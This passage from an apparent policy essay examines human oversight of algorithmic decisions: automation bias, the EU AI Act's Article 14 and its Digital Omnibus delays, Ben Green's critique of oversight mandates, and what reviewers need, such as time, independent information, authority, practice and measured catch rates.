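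*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, for example, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer handles each day. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that the people overseeing them are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards for users, but it also concludes from a comparison of Airbus and Boeing that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

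For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Skitka's two-person crews worked side by side and caught no more than individuals did. Two reviewers who don't see each other's answers are more likely to make different mistakes, though both may still defer to the same machine.

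These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them a few days before that date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The areas it mentions do not include choosing or summarising news.

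The Act covers a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply during 2030 regardless. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Critics also fear that companies will rush risky systems onto the market before the deadline.

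### Green's objection

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, thinks that rules requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight the policies require. The rules then legitimise bad systems, because an agency can defend a faulty program by pointing to the person who signs off its decisions. If the program does harm, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who bought it or the company that sold it.

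An invented case shows how this could happen. A program wrongly refuses 10 per cent of valid claims, too many for an agency to use it without review. The agency adopts it because it expects a reviewer to catch 90 per cent of those errors, which would leave 1 per cent of valid claims wrongly refused. The reviewer catches only 30 per cent of the errors, so the agency wrongly refuses 7 per cent. The reviewer has reduced the harm, but claimants are still worse off than if the agency had rejected the program.

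The first part of Green's argument is too strong as a general claim. When people were better than the machine at a task, giving them the final say produced better results than either achieved alone. The claim is much more convincing where the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, or where the reviewer has no time or means to check. The second part can hold even if reviewers are useful, because it requires only that officials overestimate them. Officials can easily do that when no one has measured what share of errors reviewers catch.

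Article 14 partly answers the objection. It presents oversight as protection against risks that remain even when a system meets the Act's other requirements, so having a reviewer is not supposed to excuse a bad program. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, likewise notes in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that oversight isn't meant to cover every risk. In practice, an organisation may still rely on a reviewer to make up for a bad program. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns of oversight that becomes "procedural theater", where a person is present in the workflow but is too weak a safeguard to matter.

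There is also a good practical case for oversight rules, because without them an agency might keep the program and dismiss the reviewer. A reviewer who can reverse decisions is valuable even if they seldom notice errors unprompted, because the people affected can point them out. In Michigan, findings that had gone to an investigator held up more often than those the computer made alone, though the cases weren't comparable. A rule could answer much of Green's objection by requiring an agency to show that its program is acceptable without a reviewer, and then to measure what the reviewer adds.

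### What a real check needs

Reviewers need enough time to examine each case. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review. In experiments, people monitored a program much better when they had no other task, which partly supports this point and is a reason to relieve reviewers of competing work. Those experiments varied the number of tasks, not the time for each decision, so how many minutes each case needs is a matter of judgement.

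Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the machine, such as a source they can call or the article behind a headline. Without it, they can only guess whether the machine is right. This claim rests mainly on logic, but experiments do show that having the information isn't enough. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges they knew to be accurate and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

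The claim that reviewers need authority to refuse the machine's output also rests mainly on reasoning, supported by what happened at real organisations. People in laboratory studies can nearly always overrule the machine, so these studies provide little evidence about reviewers who can't. MSN's remaining editors could delete a story but couldn't stop the software from publishing it. Authority also has to be easy to use, which it would not have been under the plan to make Michigan's examiners get a manager's approval to disagree with the computer.

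Practice has the most direct experimental support, from the people who went back to monitoring the engine gauges themselves and the trainees who saw the automation fail. Both findings come from small or short simulator studies. They support having editors regularly work without the program and showing them examples of each kind of mistake it makes, but they don't show how much this would help in a newsroom.

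Without measuring catch rates, nobody can tell whether the other conditions are working. The 1996 experiment indirectly supports measuring them, since one of its two successful methods returned the gauges only to people whose measured performance was poor. An employer could slip known errors into a reviewer's queue and, before publication, remove any the reviewer missed. If the reviewer caught 35 out of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 56 to 81 per cent. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and if they were much more frequent than real ones, they might keep the reviewer unusually alert. The employer would also need to count the good items that the reviewer rejected, because a reviewer can catch more errors just by rejecting more items.
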